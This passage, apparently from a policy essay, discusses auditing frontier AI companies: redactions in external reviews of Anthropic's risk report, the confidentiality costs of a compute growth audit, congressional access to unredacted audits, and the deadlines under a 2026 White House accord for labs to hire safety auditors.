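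Deeper access may also lead to more redactions, because an evaluator who sees more has more to leave out. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a lighter review, done for METR and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but redacted nothing. Two reviews are too few to establish a pattern.

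A growth audit would put more secrets at risk than a threshold check. An auditor checking the size of one run needs the model's size, the amount of training data and the chip-hours. A research ledger covering several years would also reveal which ideas the company tried, how much it spent on each and which ones it abandoned. Competitors and foreign governments would have good reason to steal it. The company could keep the ledger on its own premises and give outsiders only the hashes, but every auditor would then have to work there under supervision, which takes longer.

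Lawmakers could see more of the audit than the public does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks Congress should ask for METR's full report. A growth-rate law could give a regulator or a congressional committee a standing right to read the unredacted audit and question the auditor in private.

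### Auditors under the White House Accord

Other companies will soon have outside auditors as well. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight.

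The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies have now accepted. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

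None of these commitments mentions computing totals, model lineage or growth. They could still make a growth audit cheaper, because an auditor who has already spent a year inside a company knows its systems and staff. But the accord's six companies don't include Microsoft or Amazon, which rent computing to AI developers and hold records a compute auditor would need. An auditor would have to rely on a contract or goodwill to get either of them to confirm a cloud bill.

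The timing also matters for a chained limit. If a later law made 2026 the opening year, an auditor hired on 31 December 2026 would have started too late to observe most of that year, much like the auditor in the Irish example who missed the opening stock count. The new auditors could reduce the problem in January by copying the 2026 scheduler logs and cloud invoices before anyone deletes them. This would take little time and would not commit the companies to any limit.
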